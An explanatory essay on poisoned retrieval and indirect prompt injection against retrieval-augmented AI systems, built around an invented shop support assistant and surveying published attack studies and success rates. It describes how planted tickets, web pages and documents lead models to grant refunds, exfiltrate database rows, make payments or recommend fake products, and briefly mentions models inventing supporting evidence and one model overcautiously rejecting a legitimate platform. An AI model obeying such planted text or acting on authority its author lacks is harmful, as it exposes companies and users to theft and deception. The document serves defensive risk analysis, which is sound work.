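# How the harm from poisoned retrieval depends on what an AI system's output can do

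## Retrieved text, poisoning and privileged steps

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text relevant to a request and gives it to a language model along with the request. Without that text, the model can draw only on its training data, which leaves out last month's policy change and nearly everything in a company's own files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a guide from the data-analysis software maker KNIME, lists typical uses such as answering questions about internal documents and building a help system from old support content.

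Anyone who can write to the material a model retrieves has some influence over what the model produces. Poisoned text is text that someone wrote or altered to exert that influence. How much damage it does depends largely on how the model's output is used. A person may read the output and ignore it, or a program may pay out money based on it.

### How retrieval works

Before any request arrives, software splits each document into short passages. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbours. A separate model, the encoder, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. One encoder used in *Trustworthy RAG* produces 384 numbers per passage. The index is the collection of all these lists.

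When a request comes in, the encoder turns it into a list of numbers too, and the system looks for the passages whose lists lie closest. In the notation of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on such systems, the retrieved set for a request q and a collection D is

R(q, D) = the top k passages Dᵢ, ranked by σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

where E is the encoder and σ a measure of similarity. Giri and colleagues mostly fetched five passages per request. The model's answer is then y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where P stands for the developer's instructions.

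*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems in practice join the retrieved passages and the request in a prompt template and feed the result to the model. The developer's rules, the customer's question and a passage written by a stranger all arrive as one piece of text, rather than as the three separate inputs in the formula.

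A passage gets a high σ for being about the right subject, whether or not it is true, so a well-written lie about returns can rank as highly as the real policy. The planted passage must still win one of the k places and then outweigh the other retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks became much less effective once the collection held many more correct passages on the same question. This gives an encyclopedia some protection, but it gives less to a company with one help page on a subject and thousands of customer messages about it.

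### Who can write to the sources

Nearly anyone can write text that a system might retrieve from the public web. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who edits the Wikipedia pages from which a system builds its collection. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses by Khodayari and colleagues, which confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Only about one address in a hundred thousand contained planted instructions, but systems do not retrieve pages at random, and an author who wants a page to be retrieved can write it about whatever people ask.

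Any customer can post a review or open a support ticket, anyone who knows the address can send an email, and anyone with an editing link can write to a shared drive. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer the browser's AI agent. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps.

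Text in a company's internal database is not necessarily trustworthy, because an outsider may have written it. The programmer Simon Willison summarises a demonstration by the security firm Cato against Atlassian, whose software many companies use for tickets. An outsider files a ticket, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the instructions in the ticket run with the employee's privileges. Access controls on the database determine who may open or change a record, but not whether its text can be trusted. Employees also spread outside text when they paste a customer's message into a wiki page. Untrusted text need not be malicious, and lecture slides on agent safety from UT Austin count accidents and stale files among the untrusted sources, alongside attackers.

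### False content and embedded instructions

Poisoned text is either false content or an embedded instruction. Suppose a shop's help page gives customers 30 days to return unused goods, and somebody files a ticket containing the sentence "The shop accepts returns for twelve months, opened or not." This is false content, which misleads the model without giving it instructions. If the ticket instead contains a line telling the AI assistant to approve any refund this customer asks for, that line is an embedded instruction, and the attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced this attack and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and other systems. Tran and colleagues also distinguish documents that serve as misleading evidence from documents that carry instructions.

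The border is somewhat blurred. The taxonomy *SoK* (2026) includes instructions worded as statements of fact to evade checks that look for imperatives. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which relies on a plausible story, more than a direct order to ignore the rules.

The distinction matters to defenders because a filter that looks for commands won't find any in text that is only false. Rai trained a small language model to read the request and the fetched text together and flag attacks. On Rai's own test set, where most attacks were instructions, the detector caught 99.4% of them and a simple keyword filter caught 68.8%. Rai then ran both on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark in which each planted passage is a fluent false answer containing no command. The keyword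 filter caught none. The trained detector caught two (0.7%), fewer than the same model caught before its training (14.3%). Rai explains that these passages are malicious because they are false, while the detector had learned to look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants.

Rai is a single independent researcher, and the 99.4% comes from synthetic data made by the same generator as the training set, so that figure deserves some suspicion. The collapse on false content is easier to believe, because Giri and colleagues found the same difference with another method. Their detector combined five signals, including suspicious phrases and contradictions between documents. On general-knowledge questions, it caught all 15 samples with an appended command and none of the 15 with a swapped name or number. The sample is small, so the true detection rate for swapped details could be as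 high as 20%, and they counted a miss even when the system never fetched the altered document.

In a second test, on secure-coding rules, the detector did catch 58% of the swaps, because the altered identifiers conflicted with other documents, but most of its alarms were false. It caught none of the rules that the researchers had subtly weakened. Giri and colleagues conclude that tuning cannot fix this, because detecting a changed fact requires outside knowledge of that fact. For example, a filter can detect that "twelve months" is wrong only if it has the correct answer, 30 days.

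### Privileged steps and the confused deputy

A wrong sentence on a screen has not yet harmed anyone. A privileged step is a step after the model's output that uses authority the author of the retrieved text does not have, such as the authority to pay, publish, grant access or run code. Whether a step is privileged therefore depends on who wrote the text. A customer can ask for a refund but cannot grant one, so if the customer's ticket leads the assistant to grant it, the ticket has reached a privileged step. If the shop's finance director had written the same text, granting the refund would not be a privileged step, because the director already has the authority to grant it.

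The UT Austin slides use a similar idea, that every attack pairs an untrusted source with a "dangerous sink", such as a command shell, the file system or a cloud service. A privileged step is somewhat broader, because it also covers an answer that goes out under a company's name. The path is the chain from retrieved text, through the model's output, to a privileged step. Both embedded instructions and false content can travel along it. For example, an assistant that decides refunds by the returns policy will pay out under a false policy even if nobody has instructed it to.

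In computer security, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, then let it overwrite the billing file with debugging output.

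Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and users had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories. He proposed giving the compiler a separate token for each file that both identifies the file and carries permission to write to it. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no token for that file to pass on. The user's command in the story was ordinary, since he entered a file name where the program expected one.

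Researchers at General Analysis put instructions into support tickets in a test database run on Supabase, a database service, and then had a developer's AI assistant read the tickets. Supabase reports in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the instructions directed the assistant to pull private data and write it into a field that the attacker could see. Willison (2025) attributes the attack's success to the assistant's database role, which bypasses the rules on who may see which rows. The customer submitting the tickets lacked that role, but could exploit it by writing instructions for the assistant to read.

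### Why language models are confusable

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that nobody can repair a language model the way Hardy could repair the compiler, and bases his argument on a comparison with SQL injection, a much older attack.

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website looks up customers by pasting a visitor's text into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the query does, and may be able to steal the entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a query with a placeholder and supplying the visitor's text separately. The instruction is fixed before the text is added, so the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains. According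 to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

David C's example of the equivalent attack on a language model is a recruiter's system that uses the model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The database fix, putting untrusted text in a gap marked "data", is unavailable because a language model has no such gap. It predicts the next token from a sequence in which the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line are both tokens. Developers can mark off the CV with tags or train the model to give priority to their instructions. David C accepts that such measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He is more critical of filters that block known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. He therefore calls the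 model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of attacks rather than wait for a cure.

This argument shows that there is no guarantee of the kind a parameterised query gives, but not that models often follow planted instructions. People also read orders and quotations as one stream of words, and they mostly tell them apart. How often models fail has to be measured, and the rates vary a great deal. At least one developer agrees that there is no guarantee. Fortune quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

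A perfect parameterised query for language models would stop retrieved text from ever acting as an instruction, but it would still let false content through. The model would treat the ticket about twelve-month returns as data and use it as designed. The comparison with SQL tends to hide this problem, even though parameterised SQL queries don't stop anyone from typing a false address into a form.

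### The running example: a shop's support assistant

This example uses an imaginary online shop to compare the harm that the same poisoned text can do through different outputs. The shop's support assistant retrieves from help pages, which staff write, and from past customer tickets, which the shop indexes every night because they often contain solutions to recurring problems. The help page on returns gives customers 30 days to return unused goods.

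Someone opens a support ticket with a routine question about delivery and mentions in passing that the shop accepts returns of any item, opened or not, for twelve months. A member of staff answers the delivery question, leaves the claim about returns uncorrected, and closes the ticket. That night the system adds the ticket to its index. The ticket contains no command, so a filter for commands doesn't catch it. Some weeks later another customer asks about returning a kettle, and the planted ticket is among the five passages the system retrieves.

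Assume that the model believes it. (It might not, but assume so, in order to hold that part fixed.) The shop could have built the assistant in any of five versions, with the same model, the same index and the same ticket:

| Version | What the assistant produces | What happens to it next |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A suggested reply to the customer | A member of staff reads it, edits it and decides whether to send it |
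| Answering | A reply with citations to its sources | The customer reads it on the shop's website, under the shop's name |
| Deciding | A verdict on a refund request | The shop's payment software carries out the verdict |
| Coding | Code that connects the shop's returns system to a delivery firm's | A developer adds it to the shop's software, where it runs on every later return |
| Acting | Calls to tools, as an agent | The tools send emails and change customer accounts |

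## Why harm grows with what the output can do

The five versions of the shop's assistant all read the same planted ticket, so any difference in harm between them comes from what happens after the model produces its output. The argument that harm grows with this later step runs as follows:

1. Outsiders can write text that the system retrieves.
2. Models sometimes follow that text, or believe it.
3. The step after the model's output runs with the deployment's authority, not with that of the person who wrote the text.
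4. So the possible harm is whatever that step can do.

The argument holds even if models are fooled only now and then, as one would expect of a confusable deputy. The output's authority is mostly a matter of design. When the version of the assistant that decides refunds approves one, the money leaves the shop's bank account whether the finance director or a stranger wrote the sentence that led to the approval. The ticket can cost the shop at most what the payment software will pay out, and it may well cost nothing.

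David C argues that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, an attacker can get it to call them too. Designers should therefore assume the worst impact the attacker could have with direct access to those tools. For the shop, this means imagining that the stranger who wrote the ticket has a login to each tool. The stranger could put bad suggestions in front of staff in the drafting version, but could send emails from the shop's address and edit customers' accounts in the acting version.

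David C also relays a suggestion from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a customer's ticket could then request a refund, as the customer can, but not grant one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of AI developers, reaches the same conclusion by comparing two agents. An injection that does little in an isolated agent with narrow permissions could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes in one with broad access to files and stored passwords. The brief adds that the potential damage from any agent failure "scales directly" with the trust and permissions a user has granted. This is a stronger claim than David C's, because it suggests that potential damage is roughly proportional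 to trust and permissions, while his rule only needs an upper limit on damage. Both claims are security specialists' judgements, not measurements of losses.

### A formula for expected loss

An upper limit is not much help to a shop deciding how much to spend on protection. For that it needs an estimate of the average loss:

expected loss = requests × chance of retrieval × chance the model follows × chance the step passes its gates × loss per step

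Each chance assumes that the previous event has happened. For example, the chance that the model follows the planted text counts only cases in which the system has retrieved it. "Follows" includes believing false content as well as obeying an instruction. A gate is a check, by a person or fixed software, that can stop the step. If there is no gate, the chance of passing is 100%.

All the figures for the shop are invented. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and the system retrieves the planted ticket for 2% of them, or 200. The model adopts the false policy in 30% of those cases, producing 60 corrupted outputs. In the drafting version, staff catch 95% of them, so three wrong refunds go out at $200 each. In the deciding version, all 60 go out. In the acting version, a similar ticket gives a false rule about who may change account details, and each wrongful change costs $1,500.

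| Version | Corrupted outputs | Share that passes | Loss per step | Expected loss | If the model follows half as often | If staff also check and catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 60 | 5% | $200 | $600 | $300 | (already in place) |
| Deciding | 60 | 100% | $200 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $600 |
| Acting | 60 | 100% | $1,500 | $90,000 | $45,000 | $4,500 |

The planted ticket costs the shop 20 times as much in the deciding version as in the drafting version. The similar ticket in the acting version costs 150 times as much, with the same model and the same number of corrupted outputs. For both refunds and account changes, the gate leaves a tenth of the loss that remains when the model follows the planted instructions half as often, but this ratio depends on the figures chosen. The formula is a product, so a gate that caught half the errors would reduce the loss exactly as much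 as a model that made half as many. Gates are worth using because a good one can remove nearly all of the loss, and because an attacker can't change a fixed refund limit by rewording the ticket.

Gates also cost money, because staff have to check all 10,000 outputs to find the 60 bad ones. At $1 a check, the gate costs $10,000 a month. It saves $85,500 on account changes, which clearly justifies that cost, but only $11,400 on refunds, which barely covers it.

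Staff would probably catch fewer than 95% of the errors. A reviewer would see about 166 sound outputs for every corrupted one, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may ignore requests for approval or click through them, which creates an illusion of oversight. If staff caught only half the errors, the drafting version would lose $6,000. A reviewer who checks the draft against the retrieved ticket is even less likely to catch the error, because the ticket contains the same false policy.

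The coding version fits the formula awkwardly because a developer makes one request and the resulting code runs on every later return. The loss per step therefore has to include every run until somebody notices the problem.

### How often systems retrieve planted text

The open web contains plenty of planted text, most of it crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two investigations published in April. Google, using crawls of 2–3 billion pages a month, found 32% more malicious planted instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security firm Forcepoint found pages aimed at agents that can make payments. One page, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the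 transaction. Neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

A planted page has no effect until a system retrieves it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues point out that earlier experiments often skipped this step. In some, for example, the user asked about the latest email, which was the poisoned one.

Chang and colleagues instead planted a single item in each of 11 standard search collections, on subjects such as news, finance and science, and asked ordinary questions. The system never retrieved the item when it was just a malicious instruction, whatever the size of the collection. But once they tuned its wording to a particular question, the system retrieved it nearly every time, across all 11 collections and eight encoders, some of them commercial services. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question, and the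 defences they tried did not reliably keep the text out.

So planted instructions rarely reach a model by luck, but an attacker who can guess a question can get them there with little effort. In the formula, the chance of retrieval is then close to the share of requests in which users ask that question. The shop's 2% could mean that one customer in fifty asks about returning used goods. The planted ticket may not need tuning, because a false statement about returns is already relevant to that question.

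The factors in the formula are not independent. A stranger has little reason to tune a ticket for an assistant that only drafts replies, but more reason to spend 21 cents if doing so could obtain a $200 refund. The chance of retrieval therefore probably rises with the value of the step that follows.

### How often models believe false content

PoisonedRAG is an early attack that plants false content, and later papers use it as a baseline. In its standard form, it adds several passages for each targeted question, all supporting the same wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues retested it in a benchmark of 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 question sets. The version of the attack that requires no knowledge of the retrieval software made the system give the attacker's answer to 62% of the targeted questions in one well-known set and 81% in two others. When the researchers added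 many correct passages to the collections, those rates dropped to 3%, 5% and 8%.

Some of the newer attacks remained more effective. One, which presents the accepted answer as out of date, fell from 88% to 20% on the first set and from 96% to 44% on another. The seven defences helped less than the extra correct passages. Zhang and colleagues found that methods for detecting poisoned passages had a negligible effect on most attacks, and that the best defences, which combined several techniques, only partly worked.

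These percentages combine retrieval and belief, because an attack fails if either fails. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring belief alone, although they didn't set out to. For each question, they planted one document that told a story of new evidence overturning the old answer and gave no instructions. Four small models (roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters) gave the false answer 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and question set.

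Lu and colleagues drew their questions from collections of millions of documents but indexed only about 120 genuine passages for one set, 200 for another and some 9,000 for the third. With so few competing passages, the planted document could easily reach the top results. The figures therefore overestimate what would happen on the whole of Wikipedia. They are more informative about a shop with a single help page on returns, and the invented 30% looks modest by comparison. A large current model might well do better than these small ones, though Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading models of the time remained significantly vulnerable to poisoned passages.

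### How often models follow embedded instructions

Embedded instructions differ in that developers have trained their models against them, and the attacks' success rates have dropped quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a late 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack got past Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with a hundred. Opus 4.5 still did better than its competitors.

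By July 2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports rates within 15 attempts on the same test of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, the test has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer screen. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, to replace an older test that its models had almost stopped failing. The drop from 2025 to 2026 therefore reflects both better models and a change of test. On the new test, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5% within 15 attempts.

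Anthropic evaluated its own model here, but Claude models also rank near the top in a later independent comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind, while Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave way 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also runs this tracker and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the conclusions.

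OpenAI's own figures show that attacks succeed far more often when they are hidden in material that an agent processes than when they are typed directly into the chat. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of hidden attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The trade reporter Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives corresponding failure rates of 2.87% and 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol.

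Other tests give much worse results. The security vendor Alice tested eight leading models as business agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports that every frontier model failed in most of them. A vendor has some interest in alarming results, as much as the developers have in reassuring ones. Chang and colleagues used one poisoned email to get an agent system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to send out the keys to a user's servers in over 80% of trials.

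Instructions that people have actually planted on the web succeed less often than those that researchers write. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models complied with up to 8% of them when reading the page as plain text, and less often when the page kept its structure. When the security company Zscaler tried a real scam page on 26 models with access to a payment tool, four made the payment, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*.

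Part of this spread comes from how hard the attacker tries. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who trained small models to check that each action served the user's request before taking it. Stock attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked as weak spots.

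The same team found that training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it safer. New attacks succeeded against a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks in up to 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with at most 11 for a model trained on 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers can defeat many published filters and similar defences by adapting to them.

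Opus 5's 0.2% is an average over many attacks and scenarios, while the shop faces one ticket that its assistant reads 200 times, so putting that rate straight into the formula could mislead. The shop's 200 retrievals would then produce 0.4 corrupted outputs a month, and wrongful account changes would cost $600 instead of $90,000, a better result than any gate in the table achieves.

In the older figures for Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99%. Some combinations of attack and task evidently succeed easily, while others hardly ever do. An average of 0.2% could therefore mean that one text in 500 works every time. An attacker who found that text by testing beforehand would corrupt all 200 outputs and cost the shop $300,000. In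 a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the same two government institutes and several AI developers, attackers made over 272,000 attempts, and some succeeded against each model.

The developers' tests measure only whether a model obeys a planted command, so a low rate for embedded instructions does not apply to false content such as the shop's ticket.

### Objections

A model might refuse to change a customer's account on the basis of planted text, yet still repeat a false returns policy. If so, the model is less likely to follow planted text as the stakes rise, and the formula's ranking of the versions can reverse. Suppose the model follows the planted text in 30% of refund cases but only 3% of account-change cases. Six wrongful account changes at $1,500 each cost $9,000, which is less than the $12,000 lost on refunds.

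The objection is sound as arithmetic, but an account change costs 7.5 times as much as a refund, so the model must be at least 7.5 times as resistant to it, which means following the instruction in no more than 4% of cases. The model must also recognise that the action is grave. Some actions are obviously grave, such as deleting every file on a computer, but most grave actions in a business look routine. Staff at the shop update email addresses on accounts all day, and a change that hands an account to a thief looks the same as any other.

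Some evidence also suggests that retrieved text makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters a set of harmful requests, with and without a relevant web page. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised harmful compliance by 25% on average, compared with no page. How the model received the page made a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), answers averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same page into the prompt.

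In this study, the harmful request came from the user, the retrieved pages were genuine, and no attacker had poisoned the collection. Refusing to help with a dangerous substance is also quite different from refusing to edit a customer record. Still, the study shows that a refusal rate measured without retrieval may be too optimistic for a system that retrieves. A shop that wants to rely on the 3% would have to measure it on its own assistant, with its own tools and documents, and again whenever the model changes.

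Another objection is that companies guard powerful systems better than weak ones. A bank does not treat its payment software like its chat window. Safeguards certainly help. Anthropic reports that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of its own automated attacker against Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat puts the rate in the browser at about 31% before safeguards. After that came Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios. (If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, zero in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.)

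The formula already accounts for good guarding, which lowers the chance that the model follows or the chance that the step passes, but it may not lower them enough. Anthropic's 5.7-fold improvement on Opus 4.5, applied to the shop's account changes, would cut the loss from $90,000 to $15,750, which is still more than the shop loses on unguarded refunds.

A powerful system does not necessarily have strong guards, as the Supabase demonstration shows. Attackers also design around guards they can predict. The scam page that Zscaler tested asked for only a few dollars, and SC Media quotes a Zscaler director who suspects that the criminals chose small sums to stay within an agent's usual spending limit. Such a limit caps the loss from each payment but still lets small payments through.

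The number of readers is a more serious complication, because a wrong answer that millions of people read can do more damage than one bad payment. Suppose a public assistant answers 10 million requests and, as before, retrieves poisoned text for 2% of them and follows it in 30% of those cases. That gives 60,000 wrong answers. If one reader in ten acts on the answer and loses $20, the total loss is $120,000, which is more than the shop's account changes cost.

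Ranking systems only by how powerful their tools are gives the wrong answer in this case. The argument compares different next steps for the same number of requests, as the shop's table does, so it cannot compare a small system that makes payments with a huge one that only produces text. It still accounts for reach, because publishing is itself a privileged step. The assistant put the planted text in front of 60,000 readers under a trusted company's name, which the person who planted it had no means of doing.

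A system with a lower expected loss can have a much worse worst case. Suppose the shop's payment software stops after $20,000 of automatic refunds in a month. The deciding version then loses $12,000 a month on average and $20,000 at worst. A different assistant can export the whole customer database. Planted text has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering an export in a given month, and an export would cost $5 million. This assistant's expected loss is $5,000 a month, less than half that of the refunds, but its worst case is 250 times as bad.

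Expected loss helps a company set a budget for checks and refunds. The worst case matters more when the company is deciding whether to connect a tool, because it may not survive a $5 million loss, however unlikely. David C says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

Another reason to focus on the worst case is that the shop can find out what a tool is able to do by reading its permissions, but it can't reliably estimate how often the model will follow injected instructions. Measured rates run from a fraction of one percent to over 90%, depending on the model, the test and how long the attacker keeps trying. Often no rate is available. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from 2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for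 its Gemini 3 models. If the one-in-a-thousand estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the database assistant's expected loss becomes $50,000 and the ranking reverses.

Rating a system by its worst case is imprecise, though. If the rating ignores approval requirements, an assistant that can export the database on its own gets the same rating as one that needs two employees to approve the export.

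## Answers and citations that people rely on

When the shop's assistant only answers questions, no software acts on its output, but people do. A customer reads that the shop accepts returns for twelve months and decides what to do about the kettle. The people who act on an answer sometimes have more authority than any tool the system could have called. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, as saying that a browser AI that "can only summarize is low-risk". This is right about the risk from tools, since an attacker can't use a system to send email if it has no way to send it, but it doesn't account for what people do after reading the summary.

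### What a citation adds

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added a 12-word recommendation for a nonexistent Mexican restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the excerpt that a search returned from a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. An AI research system then wrote that Sol Azteca "is highly recommended" and cited the thread. Readers of the report saw a sourced recommendation next to real restaurants instead of the single anonymous comment they would have seen on Reddit.

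The citation gave the comment the credibility of the system that wrote the report, adding to some credibility it already had from being on Reddit. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected the top ten search results for 225 product questions. At least 52% of the first-placed results were pages where any account holder can write, such as forums and self-publishing sites. Search engines retrieve these pages because of the site's reputation, although no editor has approved the text.

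A citation also suggests that somebody has checked the claim. A footnote in a history book suggests that the author consulted the source, but a citation in a RAG system shows at most that software included the page in the model's input. Some people even use AI answers to check whether something is genuine, as in Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*.

Readers could open the source themselves. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* that users "no longer audit raw search results directly", but their study assumes this and doesn't measure it. How often readers do this matters less than one might expect, because a reader who opens a planted page finds the same claim there, and the attacker may also have added a payment form or a phone number.

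### Four ways a citation can fail

A wrong answer with a citation can come about in several ways, and opening the source exposes only some of them:

| Failure | Example at the shop | What a reader finds on opening the source |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cites a poisoned page accurately | It cites the planted ticket for the twelve-month policy | The twelve-month claim |
| It cites a sound page for a claim the page does not make | It cites the help page for the twelve-month policy | The real limit of 30 days |
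| It repeats a poisoned claim with no source | It states the twelve-month policy and cites nothing | Nothing to open |
| It invents a source, with no attacker involved | It cites a "returns charter" that the shop never wrote | No such document |

Companies that test their assistants often check whether the cited page supports the answer. That check catches the misused help page and the invented charter, but not the planted ticket, because the ticket does support the answer. Improving citation accuracy therefore doesn't stop an assistant from accurately citing poisoned pages.

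The third failure is the hardest to trace because, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov point out, a poisoned page can influence a report that never cites it. A company that searches its logs for citations of that page will therefore undercount the damage.

Real cases sometimes combine these failures. Luo and Chen found that when a model recommended a fake product, it was 1.5 to 11 times as likely to add claims that the product was popular, citing, for example, "community discussion" that appeared nowhere in the altered pages. The model was making up evidence for a product the attacker had supplied. Forcepoint found a web page with an embedded instruction to credit its content to a named person and recommend him for consulting work. A model that followed the instruction could give an answer that was correct except for the credit.

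### Experiments on planted recommendations

Companies already pay to appear in AI answers. The industry calls this generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization, and its methods range from writing clearer product pages to posting fake reviews. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, cites an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues (2025) on commercial systems, in which manipulated text raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. According to the survey, the experiment establishes that the vulnerability exists, but the researchers controlled the pages and the products have changed since.

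Luo and Chen gave twelve models ten genuine search results for each of 225 products. In the top three results, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and left the rest of each page unchanged. The models recommended the invented brand for 13.3% to 73.8% of the products, depending on the model. No model recommended it in 275 trials with the original pages. When a model did recommend the invented brand, it ranked that brand first 57% of the time.

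This test favors the attacker, who gets all three top results and uses praise that real customers wrote for a real product. When one altered page ranked first, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake product 27% of the time. The same page had almost no effect when it ranked lower.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer IT, and let the models run further searches before answering. On average, the models gave the attacker's recommendation 0.3% of the time when a planted page contained a hidden instruction, 14.2% when a planted page was made to look like an institution's, and 24.8% when three apparently independent planted pages agreed with each other. The most successful attack, at 37.2%, used a fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both.

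The two studies conflict on which models are safe. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted product in Chen and colleagues' test, but it recommended the fake brand 49.8% of the time in Luo and Chen's. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake brand least often in Luo and Chen's test (13.3%) but endorsed the planted product most often in Chen and colleagues' (31.4%).

The designs of the two tests probably explain much of this. Luo and Chen asked for a numbered list of recommendations from a fixed set of pages, so a model that rejected a page couldn't search for others. In the other test, it could search again or give advice without naming a product. In a side test on add-on software for AI agents, Sonnet's caution also led it to reject a legitimate platform in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. Neither ranking is a general measure of safety, so a company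 would have to test its own assistant on the kind of question it handles.

In both studies, the researchers inserted the planted text directly into the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov also measured how often such text would reach the results without being inserted. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research systems, which search the web many times and write a report with citations. Within a topic, the systems kept retrieving the same few forum threads and videos, however the user phrased the question. An attacker can therefore post on one popular thread without having to guess how users will word their questions.

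The researchers simulated such a post by adding about 13 words to the search excerpt of one frequently retrieved page per topic. The page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the invented product or business. Multiplying the two rates gives 22% to 37% of all reports, the figure to use for expected loss. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, a 2026 benchmark, splits the process into exposure, adoption, verification and endorsement, because a single success rate does not show where a system failed.

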